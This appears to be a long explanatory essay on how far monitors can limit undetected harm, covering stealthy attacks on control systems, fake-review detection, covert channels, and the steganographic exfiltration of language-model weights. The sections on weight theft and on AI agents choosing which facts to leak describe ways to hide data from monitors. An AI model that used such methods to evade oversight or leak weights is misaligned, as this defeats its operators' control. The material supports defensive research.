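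With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented any undetected spill. The 170-minute figure is based on about three false alarms in eight hours, so the true interval could easily be half or twice as long.

The tank example shows how a graded limit can prevent an all-or-nothing harm. The tank cannot spill if the monitor holds the attacker to a lag of 29 cm, but it can if the monitor allows 31 cm. The attacker also had limited time, because the inlet shut when the false reading reached 0.8 metres, whereas the acidity attack had no such natural end.

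To get realistic false alarms, the researchers recorded more than 200 gigabytes of network traffic at a large working water facility in the United States. They calculated how far ten-minute attacks could have shifted the recorded signals without raising an alarm. For the same time between false alarms, CUSUM again allowed less deviation than the stateless test. Many of the facility's signals rose and fell together. When the model predicted a signal from a closely related one as well as from its own past, undetected attacks could cause even less deviation, provided that the attacker could falsify only one of the two signals.

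These attacks were hypothetical, so no controller could respond to them. Tadj's results suggest that a controller's response can make a real difference, at least to detection. False alarms would also be frequent at full scale. The facility had 106 controllers reporting to a central one. If each had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 170 minutes, as the research tank's did, the operators would receive one about every 96 seconds.

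Finally, the researchers simulated a power grid that should run at 60 hertz. The attacker controlled the equipment that adjusts power output, not the sensors. A model that used the controller's commands limited the undetected deviation to about a tenth of what a model based only on past readings allowed. CUSUM again did better than the stateless test, except at settings that produced a false alarm every two or three seconds.

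The type of controller mattered as much as the monitor. With a proportional controller, which responds only to the present error, the attacker could hold the frequency far from 60 hertz indefinitely. A proportional-integral controller also adds up past errors, much as CUSUM does, and keeps increasing its correction until the error is gone. The monitor's model predicted that the frequency would respond to that growing correction, so to stay undetected the attacker had to weaken the attack until it stopped entirely, leaving no lasting deviation.

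The temporary deviation could still be large. Urbina and colleagues noted that a sudden shift of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators beyond repair, so a brief attack may be enough. The better controller also did not reduce the lasting effect of false sensor readings. A grid cannot use such controllers everywhere, because several working in parallel can make it unstable.

These simulations probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the simulated attacker knew exactly how much electricity consumers would use. Without that knowledge, an attacker manipulating the power equipment would risk triggering an alarm whenever demand changed unexpectedly, and would have to limit the attack to avoid detection. An attacker who falsifies a sensor does not face that uncertainty, because they control exactly what the monitor receives.

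### How much the attacker has to know

Later researchers adopted this approach. In *Optimization-based attack against control systems with CUSUM-based anomaly detection*, Gualandi, Maggio and Papadopoulos treat the maximum deviation in the plant as the standard definition of a stealthy attack's impact. Tadj applied the approach to the simulated production plant, measuring harm as a penalty for straying from the plant's operating targets. Tadj set each monitor to raise a false alarm in about 1% of ten-hour runs, and the attacker knew the plant and the monitor exactly.

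| Increase in penalty from an undetected attack on the energy meter | CUSUM | Test on the last ten readings |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, frequent readings | 121% | 361% |
| Noisy, infrequent readings | 93% | 197% |

The running total (CUSUM) again allowed the attacker to do much less harm than the short memory did. But the attacker still roughly doubled the penalty without making an alarm more likely than on an ordinary day.

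Tadj then tested an attacker who knew the plant and the threshold but could not see the monitor's running total. This attacker set off an alarm in 26% of runs with accurate sensors and 29% with noisy ones. A more cautious version stayed undetected in 94% of runs and gave up little by being cautious, since it still raised the penalty by 111% with accurate sensors and 79% with noisy ones. Errors in the attacker's model of the plant hindered it more. With errors of 5% to 20%, even the cautious attacker was detected in 36% to 57% of runs with accurate sensors. Tadj warned that this protection may not last, because someone who watches a plant for long enough can learn how it behaves.

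The defender needs an accurate model too. When the simulated plant differed from the monitor's model by 20%, CUSUM raised false alarms in 41% of ordinary runs at the thresholds Tadj had set using the model. After recalibration on each plant, CUSUM detected a fixed falsification of the energy meter in only 24% of runs, compared with 84% when the model was exact. The test with the short memory did better than the recalibrated CUSUM. This comparison used attackers who did not adapt, so it does not show which test would limit an adaptive attacker to less harm.

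Measuring undetected harm can also change which improvements seem worthwhile. In the noisy version of the plant, more precise sensors barely improved detection and made small undetected attacks more harmful. The same false energy reading raised the penalty by 33% with the original sensors and by 47% to 55% with precise ones, because the controller's estimate then relied more heavily on the sensors. A second energy meter helped far more, as long as the attacker could reach only one meter. A fully informed attacker could then raise the penalty by about 15% undetected, compared with 93% when there was a single meter. But if both meters sent their readings through the same compromised device, the attacker could raise the penalty by 167%.

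### Which harm, and for how long?

Because the measure is a rate, a good score may mean only that the harm arrives later. In the acidity experiment, no model could keep the water within safe limits indefinitely. The two extra minutes that the best model provided are useful if an independent safety device or an attentive operator would step in during that time, but they are of little use if someone tests the water by hand once an hour.

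The curves also compare monitors with each other, not with having no monitor. Measuring how much harm a monitor prevents requires a separate estimate of what an attacker would do unwatched, which depends on what else would stop a reckless attacker.

Someone must also decide which harm to measure. In Tadj's plant, a false inventory count of fixed size left the penalty for missed targets almost unchanged but increased spoilage by 6.5%. A manager who tracked only the penalty would have concluded that the inventory sensor needed no protection. The choice also matters for the power grid, where the proportional-integral controller scores perfectly on lasting deviation but may score badly on the brief deviations that break generators. Urbina and colleagues expected designers to choose a measure of harm for their own system. *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS* gives two examples: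 the most electricity a thief can take undetected, and the highest pressure an undetected attack can produce in a chemical reactor. Keeping the threshold below 1.8 was enough to keep the reactor's pressure safe.

The calculated maximum may be too low because the attackers in these studies are greedy, meaning they choose the most damaging step available at each moment and do not plan ahead. Tadj acknowledged that an attacker who planned over the whole period could do more harm.

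"Undetected" here also means only that the monitor raises no alarm. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) points out that such an attack stops the usual false alarms, and an operator might notice their absence. The paper contrasts this with a hidden attack, which raises alarms exactly as often as innocent behaviour does. Tunga and colleagues noted that hidden attacks can push a process arbitrarily far off course unless the operator has other ways to detect them. The curve does not cover hidden attacks, although an operator who has learned to dismiss a false alarm every few hours might well dismiss the alarms from a hidden attack too.

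For some other attacks the measure has no upper limit, because an attacker who controls all the sensors and equipment can drive the process to any state while keeping the residuals at zero.

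## Can a limit on undetected harm be guaranteed?

The experiments on tanks and power grids measured how much harm particular attacks did. Those measurements give only a lower limit on the residual harm, since an attacker who planned further ahead might have done more. An upper limit requires a proof that no attack, tried or untried, can exceed it without raising an alarm.

The CUSUM formula from the tank example gives a simple upper limit. For any n false readings, the running total is at least the sum of the n residuals minus n allowances of δ. If there is no alarm, the total is at most τ, so the residuals add up to at most τ + n × δ, and the reported level can differ from the true one by no more than that. This limit applies to any attacker, not just a greedy one, but it assumes that the true level stays constant. If the attacker could also open the drain, the tank could empty while the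 sensor reported no change. Every residual would be zero, so the formula would no longer limit the gap between the reported and true levels.

A detector can do well in a test without putting any limit on undetected harm. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, tested a standard statistical detector on simulated jet-engine data, split into windows of 30 operating cycles. The attacker wanted healthy engines sent for immediate maintenance. With no defence, a fixed attack achieved this in 70% of healthy windows, and the detector stopped it every time. But an attacker who knew the alarm threshold and stayed below it succeeded in 50% of healthy windows. The detector scored how unusual the sensor data looked, and nothing tied that score to the engine's predicted life, which the attacker wanted to change.

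### What the limit depends on

Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, reviewed two decades of work on calculating how vulnerable control systems are. They distinguish measures of impact, resources and risk. Impact is the residual harm, written as a problem to solve:

impact = the largest J(a) among all attacks a for which f(r) ≤ τ

Here J is the harm, r the residuals that the attack produces, f the monitor's measure of suspicion, and τ the alarm threshold.

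Most of this work assumes that the attacker knows everything about the plant, the controller, the detection test and its threshold. Few real attackers know that much, but a limit calculated this way doesn't depend on keeping any of it secret. The work usually also assumes, in the defender's favor, that the attacker can alter either the sensor readings or the commands to the equipment, but not both. This simplifies the calculation but may be false in practice.

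Even then, the limit may be too high to be very useful. In one of the review's examples, an operator wants to keep the water level steady in the sixth of seven connected tanks but has a sensor only in the first. An attacker who tampers with the water supply can badly disturb the level in the sixth tank while the first stays close enough to normal to avoid an alarm.

A resource measure counts the sensors or pieces of equipment that an attacker must control to stay undetected. For instance, a motor's speed and torque are linked, so falsifying only the speed may produce an impossible combination, and the attacker has to falsify the torque as well. In a standard test model of a power grid, the count was two for the most exposed of five generators and six for the best protected.

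Anand and colleagues treat a high count as a sign that an attack is unlikely, but a high count does not limit the harm if the attack happens anyway. Six components may be no harder to reach than one if they all send their data through the same device, as the two energy meters did in Tadj's worst case. The count can also change abruptly when the system does, for example when a local grid disconnects from the main one.

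Researchers use risk measures when they don't assume that everyone knows the plant exactly. Suppose an operator thinks a plant behaves in one of three ways. An undetected attacker could spill at most 10 litres in the first case, which has a 60% chance, 20 litres in the second, which has a 30% chance, and 100 litres in the third, which has a 10% chance. The average of these worst cases, weighted by their chances, is 22 litres. There is a 90% chance that the worst case is no more than 20 litres, and it cannot exceed 100. Researchers use all three kinds of figure, but only the last, here 100 litres, is a guaranteed limit.

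An attacker's ignorance of the plant helps the defender most when the defender knows the plant better. An attack built on a slightly wrong model of the plant leaves residuals. An operator with an accurate model can recognise these as signs of an attack, but one with a rough model may attribute them to errors in that model.

Anand and colleagues list realistic assumptions about knowledge as one of the field's open problems. They also note that most of these measures apply only to linear systems, and that the calculations become very slow for large systems such as the Swedish power grid, which has about 3,100 state variables.

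### Attacks that never show in the readings

An attacker who controls all of a plant's sensors and equipment must also know the plant exactly to drive it anywhere while keeping the residuals at zero. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes how such an attacker could take many different actions on a plant without the original controller detecting them. The monitor receives the readings an untouched plant would have sent. Anand and colleagues call these attacks "provably undetectable". The defender's only protection is whatever the attacker does not know or cannot access.

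Some attacks are invisible even when the attacker cannot touch the sensors. Imagine two connected tanks on a scale, which is the only sensor. Pumping water from one tank to the other doesn't change the total weight, so one tank can run dry while the reading stays the same.

Control engineers use the term zero dynamics for internal motions that never show in a system's output. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proved that an attack on a linear system is undetectable exactly when it excites only these motions. The result applies to every monitor that relies on the output, because the output contains no evidence of the attack. In their simulations, undetectable attacks destabilized a small power grid and stole water from a reservoir.

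They also proved that sending test signals into the plant does not help a monitor against such an attacker. In a linear system, the effects of the test signal and the attack add up, so the plant's response to the test is the same with or without the attack. Test signals can still expose a cruder attacker who replays old sensor recordings, because the recordings lack the response to the new signal.

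The damage a hidden motion can do depends on the plant. In some plants the motion dies away unless the attacker keeps driving it, but in others it grows by itself, which makes the calculated impact infinite.

The direct remedy is to add a sensor. A second scale under one of the two tanks would reveal the pumping at once. *Geometrical Characterization of Sensor Placement for Cone-Invariant and Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) looks for the smallest number of sensors that would expose such attacks in certain kinds of system. Engineers can also restrict the commands a plant will accept. Anand and colleagues describe designs in which no sequence of accepted commands can bring the plant to a dangerous state, whether or not anyone detects the attack. But tight restrictions make the plant perform worse in normal operation.

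### What a lower threshold buys

An attacker who can falsify every sensor but cannot touch the equipment often does face a limit. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* derives one for the estimation error, which is the gap between a plant's true state and the controller's estimate of it:

limit under attack = G_d × ε + G_a × τ

Here ε is the size of the largest natural disturbance. G_d and G_a are constants for a given system that measure how strongly it amplifies disturbances and false readings, respectively. Since G_a multiplies the threshold, the limit falls linearly as the operator lowers the threshold.

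In the paper's worked example, ε is 0.5, G_d is 9.97 and G_a is 8.36. Without an attack, the error never exceeds 1.22. The lowest threshold that rules out false alarms entirely is 1.72. The formula then gives these limits:

| Alarm threshold | Limit on the error under attack |
|---|---|
| 1.72 (no false alarms) | 19.4 |
| 1.29 (a quarter lower) | 15.8 |
| 0.86 (half) | 12.2 |
| 0 | 5.0 |

Even with the alarm threshold set to zero, which would cause constant false alarms, the limit on undetected harm is four times the ordinary error. An attacker who replaces the readings also denies the controller the information it needs to track natural disturbances.

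In this example, lowering the threshold by a quarter reduces the limit by 19%. The same cut added few false alarms in many of the paper's 1,000 random systems. The paper also proves that if an operator allows no false alarms, the limit under attack can't be lower than the ordinary limit. In practice, it will nearly always be higher.

The proved limit is fairly accurate, which matters because such limits can be too pessimistic to use. With an estimator designed to resist attacks, the limit was at most 1.07 times the true worst case in 90% of 1,000 random systems, and 1.44 times in the least accurate case.

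An operator can use the limit to decide how much to trust the readings. The paper simulates a safety filter, a program that overrides any command that would take the plant out of a safe region. An attacker steered the plant out of the region by sending false readings when the filter allowed for errors of up to 1.22, but the same attack failed when it allowed for errors of up to 19.4. To allow for such large errors, though, the filter has to keep the plant much further from the edge of the region, even when nobody is attacking.

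No such limit exists for an unstable plant, which moves further and further from its intended state unless it is constantly corrected, like a broomstick balanced on a hand. Its controller needs accurate readings all the time, so even slightly falsified ones can make the error grow without limit. *Peak Bounds* recommends a local controller that keeps the plant stable without relying on the network the attacker has entered.

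### A limit on speed

Arunkumar and colleagues designed their own monitor, ConfGuard, for language-model agents that manage industrial maintenance. The agent receives a prediction of how many operating cycles a machine has left, looks up the right procedure and orders the work. An attacker who slightly alters the sensor data can make a healthy engine look nearly worn out, so the agent orders needless maintenance. They call this a "false alarm", although the monitor raises no alarm.

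ConfGuard relies on a physical fact about wear: an engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. The monitor takes the last 30 predictions that it accepted, works out what they imply for the present, and refers the case to a person if the new prediction is too far off. Arunkumar and colleagues compared it with a simpler monitor that checks each prediction against a fixed range. In both cases the attacker knew the thresholds and stayed within them:

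| Share of healthy windows in which the attacker could cause needless maintenance | Fixed range | ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|
| One falsified window after an honest history | 52.9% | 4.6% |
| Every window falsified | 100% | 63.8% |

On data without attacks, ConfGuard raised an alarm in 2.7% of windows. These trials used 100 simulated engines and a fixed decision rule in place of the language model. The persistent attacker also had somewhat more control over the predictions than a real one would, so 63.8% is probably too high.

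The persistent attacker does so much better because ConfGuard compares each prediction with earlier ones that it accepted. Once those are false too, it checks false predictions against other false ones. ConfGuard raised no alarm before the first needless order on any of the 100 engines.

ConfGuard does guarantee a maximum rate of drift. Each accepted prediction can differ from the recent history by only a limited amount, so by the paper's calculation an attacker needs at least 3.4 windows to make an engine in full health look due for maintenance. The windows overlap, with a new one starting every operating cycle, so the guaranteed delay is only about four cycles.

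Four cycles would be enough if someone independently checked the engine within that time. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a version of the monitor that updated its standard of comparison only at inspections, which the attacker could not falsify. Inspecting every 25 cycles reduced the attacker's success from 63.8% of healthy windows without inspections to 48.0%. Inspecting every 50 cycles raised it slightly, to 65.5%, because the older record no longer described the engine well and the monitor had to accept a wider range of predictions. A steady downward drift might also be suspicious in itself, but they did not test a monitor that checked for one.

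A lower threshold helps little against a persistent attacker, because it limits only the size of each step and the attacker can take many steps. In a version of ConfGuard that remembered only five predictions, stricter settings reduced the attacker's success only from 86.8% to 77.5%, while raising false alarms from 3.0% to 16.5% of windows and the cost of staff time from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

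Needless maintenance is also the cheaper of the two harms an attacker could cause. Arunkumar and colleagues put its cost at $200, compared with $50,000 for a failure that nobody prevented because the engine looked healthy. The persistent attacker could hide the danger in 22.1% of the windows from failing engines, whether the monitor was ConfGuard, the fixed range or absent. The only limit was that the prediction software happened to be hard to push toward a healthy reading.

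A limit on undetected harm doesn't cover disruption by attackers who don't mind being noticed. Such an attacker could set off ConfGuard's alarm in 96.1% of cases, leaving human staff to make almost every decision.

### Fake reviews and camouflage

ConfGuard's guarantee is weak because the attacker can shape the history that the monitor relies on. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents a measure of suspicion that attackers cannot lower in this way, and uses it to limit the sale of fake reviews and followers. A seller of fake reviews controls many accounts, which review the products of paying customers. To look normal, the accounts also review popular products unrelated to the fraud, a tactic the paper calls camouflage.

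FRAUDAR treats the reviews as a network of links between accounts and products, and searches for groups with unusually many links inside them. It gives each group S a score:

g(S) = (sum of 1 / log(d + 5) over all reviews inside the group) / (number of accounts and products in the group)

Here d is the total number of reviews that the product has received, so a review counts for less if the product is more popular. Adding reviews of honest hotels as camouflage doesn't change the fraudulent group's score, because those reviews go to products outside the group and don't affect the links between the seller's accounts and the customers' products. Wagner and Soto, by contrast, could hide an attack from pH by adding harmless system calls.

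FRAUDAR starts with the whole network, removes the least suspicious account or product one at a time, and keeps the highest-scoring group left at any step. Hooi and colleagues proved that this group's score, g*, is at least half the highest score of any group in the network. No group of fraudsters can therefore score more than 2g*, however good its camouflage.

To turn this into a number of reviews, suppose the seller has m accounts and n customers, and that at least a share λ of each customer's reviews are fake. Each account reviews a product at most once, so a customer has at most m fake reviews and at most m/λ reviews in total. Each fake review then adds at least 1 / log(m/λ + 5) to the sum in the score, which gives the limit:

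number of fake reviews ≤ 2 × (m + n) × g* × log(m/λ + 5)

The proof holds even if the attackers know the whole network and exactly how FRAUDAR works, and use as much camouflage as they like. But it assumes that customers want a noticeable boost. Hooi and colleagues set λ to one half in their calculations, so their figures do not cover a restaurant that adds ten fake reviews to a thousand honest ones.

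For a collection of TripAdvisor reviews, they calculated that a seller with 50 accounts and between 100 and 1,000 customers could supply fewer than 2% of the possible fake reviews without being detected. The 50 accounts could give each customer at most 50 fake reviews, so fewer than 2% means an average of less than one per customer, which few customers would pay for.

FRAUDAR also found what looks like real fraud. In Twitter data from 2009, it picked out 4,031 accounts that followed 4,313 others, with 68% of the possible links between the two groups present. In a sample of the followers, 57% were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen accounts.

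The limit is looser where honest users form dense groups, because these groups raise g*. Of the four networks that Hooi and colleagues examined, TripAdvisor had the tightest limit and Amazon had the loosest.

The limit also rises with the number of accounts. With 100 customers and λ at one half, a seller who goes from 50 accounts to 5,000 can supply about 67 times as many fake reviews under the same g*. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) cites a much larger real campaign on the Chinese social network Weibo, in which 3 million fake accounts followed only 20 customers. Only about three in a million of the possible links within that group existed, which is close to the normal level. The paper reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to fraud spread this thinly.

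## Does limiting hidden communication limit the harm it can do?

FRAUDAR's limit on fake reviews also limits harm, because one fake review does about as much damage as another. Leaked facts differ far more in the damage they can do, so limiting how much information leaks may not limit harm in the same way. Computer scientists have worked on such limits since Lampson asked, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), how to stop a program that handles secrets from passing them on.

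### The confinement problem

Lampson imagined a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The program might do its job perfectly and still leak the data to the program's owner. A customer who gets wrong results can show them as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The customer therefore wants to confine the program, meaning to run it so that it cannot transmit anything to anyone else.

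A program can still leak data when its files and messages are blocked. The owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program could encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The program could also vary how heavily it uses the computer, so that another program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed. Lampson called a channel like this, which nobody intended for communication, a covert channel. A suitable code can get a message through reliably however faint the effect is, though perhaps very slowly.

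The customer can stop leaks through the bill by calculating the amount herself from published prices, as firms do when they send a purchase order. Covert channels are harder to close because the operating system would have to control the program's effect on the computer, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. For customers willing to accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option of limiting how much the covert channels could carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner reached a similar view in 1975, concluding that closing covert channels seemed to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

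### Official limits on leakage

The US government took the cheaper option. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) set standards for computers that process classified information. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three figures:

| Rate of a covert channel | Official view |
|---|---|
| More than 100 bits per second | "High", and not appropriate in a system that claims to be secure |
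| More than 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to record the channel's use, wherever possible |
| Less than 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings |

The figure of 100 bits per second was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, and it did not seem right to call a computer secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a terminal could print them. Slow channels were tolerated because many were deeply embedded in a system's design, and slowing them further would often have slowed legitimate users too. Administrators could at least monitor faster channels that were impractical to remove.

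A hidden channel limited to one bit per second can still leak 86,400 bits a day, or about four pages of text. It would leak a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes.

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, show that lowering a covert channel's rate can also slow down honest users. They believed that practical high-security systems could never eliminate covert channels entirely. In one of their examples, 15 users of a database must all approve each update. A spy among them can send one bit to an outside accomplice by approving or rejecting the accomplice's update. The system can obscure this signal by making users reject updates at random. If each user rejects 10% of them, the channel's capacity (its highest reliable long-run rate) falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But an honest user then needs almost five attempts, on average, to get an update through.

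### The square-root law

The official figures limit how fast a channel can run even if nobody is monitoring it. A sender who must also evade a monitor usually has to send more slowly. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, calculated how much more slowly a radio transmitter must send.

In their model, the signal reaches both the intended receiver and a monitor, and both also pick up random noise. The monitor knows the statistics of the noise and of the signal, and has to decide whether it is receiving noise alone or noise plus a signal. Write α for its chance of raising a false alarm and β for its chance of missing a real transmission. For a monitor that guesses blindly, the two add up to 1. The sender wants to keep the monitor close to that level:

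α + β ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is a small number that the sender chooses. Let P be the power of the signal, σ² the power of the noise at the monitor, and n the number of times the sender uses the channel. For a weak signal, Bash and colleagues show that the sender meets the target if

(P / 2σ²) × √(n/2) ≤ ε

The left side grows with n because a longer recording gives the monitor more evidence. To compensate, the sender has to reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n. A weak signal carries information in proportion to its power, so each use carries an amount proportional to 1/√n. Over n uses, the total is proportional to n × 1/√n, which is √n. A sender who tries to exceed this in the long run will either almost certainly set off the alarm or send something the receiver can't reliably decode.

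Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give a formula for the size of the total. Suppose that the monitor and the receiver have equally noisy reception, and that the sender keeps α + β at 0.9 or more. About 0.2 × √n bits can then get through:

| Uses of the channel | Hidden bits | Uses per hidden bit |
|---|---|---|
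| 10,000 | 20 | 490 |
| 1,000,000 | 204 | 4,900 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,040 | 49,000 |

Going from 10,000 uses to 1,000,000 multiplies the hidden total by ten but cuts the rate per use to a tenth. This limit is much tighter than the one CUSUM put on the water tank, where the allowance let the drift grow almost in proportion to time. The monitor in the square-root law needs no allowance because the strength of the noise is known.

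*Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) lists results showing that the sender can again transmit at a steady rate if the monitor is unsure how strong the noise is. A steady signal can then pass for slightly stronger noise. Ahmadi and colleagues find that the law still holds when other, public signals are present, if the monitor subtracts them as well as it can and knows how much error remains. That error acts as extra noise and gives the sender more room, just as a cruder model gave the attacker more room in the water-treatment experiments.

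The monitor also has to judge the recording as a whole. If it started over every 10,000 uses, the sender could hide 20 bits in each batch, for a total of about 2,000 bits over a million uses instead of 204.

The original proof also assumes that the monitor only listens and does not jam the signal, and that the sender and receiver share a secret the monitor doesn't have. Later work showed that the sender and receiver don't need the secret if the receiver gets a clearer signal than the monitor does.

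The square-root law does not hold for every channel. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) mentions that messages hidden in the timing of a queue can flow at a steady rate if the sender and receiver share a long enough secret key. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) proved a square-root law for a broad class of channels, but had to exclude those where a mixture of signals can look exactly like silence. On such a channel, listening longer gives the monitor no more evidence.

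Text written by a language model has a similar weakness. The model chooses each token, which is a word or part of a word, partly at random. An intruder who controls those choices can use them to carry data while each token still appears as often as it normally would. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that such methods can hide almost as much data as the randomness of the text allows. The square-root law therefore doesn't limit how much an intruder can hide from a monitor that only reads the text.

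### Stealing a model through its own answers

Rinberg and colleagues wanted to protect a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In their scenario, an intruder controls the server that answers users' questions and hides the weights in the answers, which an accomplice collects. The defender's main advantage is the size of the file. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits long.

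The defence removes most of the randomness that the intruder could use to hide data. A computer calculates its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed, so a second, trusted server that knows the seed can work out which token should have come next. Checking an answer this way takes less computing than writing it, and the server can check a random sample. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, checking about 460 gives a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

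The two servers do not always agree, because small rounding differences can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. About 2% of tokens in these experiments were uncertain for this reason, and the intruder has to hide the data among them. Rinberg and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the leak by counting every token that the check would accept at each position and assuming that the intruder could make full use of them all. Real attacks would probably leak data more slowly than this limit.

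On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, the check left the intruder less than 0.5% of the original capacity, so the theft would take at least 200 times as long. If a provider sends out about a terabyte of answers a day, an intruder could steal a one-terabyte model in a day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it.

That gives the provider time to find the intruder by other means, and the stolen model may be out of date by the time the theft is complete. But the limit is a share of the traffic, so a provider that sends ten times as many answers would have only about 20 days. The invented firm had the same problem when ten clerks each stayed under the review threshold.

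The estimate also assumes that the intruder has no other way to get data out, cannot tamper with the seeds, the logs or the trusted server, and cannot predict which answers the server will check. The false alarm rate is unclear, since the paper gives it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. For 500-token answers, the first rate would mean up to about five false alarms per answer, and the second about one in every 20 answers.

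Rinberg and colleagues let each provider decide how to combine single-token results into an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tried the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token the check classes as dangerous. Over 250 answers from an honest server, this rule raised a false alarm at least 98% of the time. It also never detected an intruder who did not know the seeds.

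They then built a stateful test that keeps a running measure of the evidence. The measure starts at 1, rises when suspicious mismatches turn up more often than on an honest server, and triggers an alarm at 200. They proved that the chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs, as long as honest traffic stays similar to the traffic they used to set up the test.

This monitor detected every intruder who did not know the seeds, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Those intruders leaked between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token. An intruder who knew the seeds could change only close choices, where honest mismatches are common, but this slowed the leak. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token every time within 250 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never detected a slightly faster leak of 0.030 bits per token, because honest runs of that model already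 produce many mismatches.

The undetected leak ran at roughly one five-hundredth of full speed, which is about 16 bits per unchecked token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues think limiting leaks to such rates might slow the theft of weights enough, but would not protect small secrets.

### When a few bits are enough

Moskowitz and Kang had warned about small secrets in 1994. They described a channel that sends one bit at a time, with each bit taking twice as long as the one before. After n bits, the average rate is

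n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per unit of time

Each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before, so the average rate falls towards zero as more bits are sent, and the channel's capacity is zero. Yet the first four bits arrive without error in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units of time. Moskowitz and Kang proposed that security standards should also specify how short a message a system may leak, and how accurately and quickly it may do so.

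Schroeder de Witt's warning about tight caps on leaks depends on AI agents being able to choose what they leak. He argues that an ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a customer's records, but AI agents can pick it out. If the agents share enough background knowledge, the receiver can also work out which question the sender would choose to answer, so the sender only needs to send "yes" or "no".

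On this view, a limit on leaks still limits harm if the sender isn't choosing strategically, if the sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge to settle on the same damaging fact, or if the limit is too low for that fact to get through.

The contrast with ordinary programs seems overdrawn, because the dishonest owner of Lampson's program could have written it to leak only credit scores. An AI agent, however, might recognise a damaging fact that its makers had not thought of. There is only indirect evidence that two agents could settle on the same fact without a prior agreement. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models converged on the same choices in coordination games, and preliminary work suggesting that this depends on repeated contact and shared materials. A human intruder and an accomplice can agree on a code beforehand, so only the limit on how much the intruder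 can send protects the secret.

The size of the secret then matters a great deal. The table below compares the rate that the US guideline accepted with the leak that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues failed to detect, assuming answers of about 280 tokens, the average for that model:

| Secret | Bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Answers at 0.03 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has a certain disease | 1 | 1 second | 1 |
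| Which of a million people is an informant | 20 | 20 seconds | 3 |
| An encryption key | 128 | 2 minutes | about 15 |
| A customer database of one gigabyte | 8 billion | 250 years | about 940 million |
| Model weights of one terabyte | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | about 940 billion |

Schroeder de Witt's objection clearly holds for the disease, the informant and the key. Making the channel ten times slower would barely protect them, since even the key would then leak in about 21 minutes. The objection does not hold for the model weights, and he accepts that ordinary limits often work when the harm is spread over many bits. The database falls in between, because stealing all of it would take centuries but stealing a single customer's record would not.

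Capping the total amount leaked, rather than the rate, can partly protect a medium-sized secret. If the informant is one of a million people and only 10 bits about their identity ever leak, about a thousand people remain under suspicion. A yes-or-no fact gets even partial protection only if the cap is below one bit.

How many bits an attacker needs also depends on what the attacker already has. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder might copy an encrypted backup of the weights from another system. After that, only the decryption key has to leak, so limits that would slow the theft of a terabyte of weights no longer help.

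Operators can replace some short secrets before they leak in full. At a leak rate of one bit every ten seconds, an operator who replaces a 128-bit key every five minutes loses no more than a quarter of any one key. Moskowitz and Kang also helped design the pump, a device that passes messages from a less secret system to a more secret one. It sends its acknowledgements after random delays, which makes it hard to leak even a short message quickly. They reported that the pump did this without sacrificing performance.

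A diagnosis or an informant's name can't be replaced after a leak, as a key can. Schroeder de Witt concludes that designers should limit what a leak can lead to, much as engineers can block commands that would wreck a plant. That may work when the leaked fact is a means to another harm, such as a break-in. When the disclosure is itself the harm, as with a diagnosis, the safest course is to keep the fact away from any program that doesn't need it.

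## Do people who know they are watched do less harm?

The calculations for water tanks and covert channels assume an attacker who goes exactly as far as the monitor allows. Real rule-breakers may stop short of that limit, or may not think about the monitor at all. Researchers have checked this for two groups, insider traders and athletes who dope to increase the oxygen their blood can carry.

### Insiders and a tougher prosecutor

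Insider trading means buying or selling shares based on important information that isn't public yet, such as news of a coming takeover. Stock exchanges and regulators watch for unusual prices and trading volumes just before company announcements. An insider who buys more shares makes more money but is also easier to notice.

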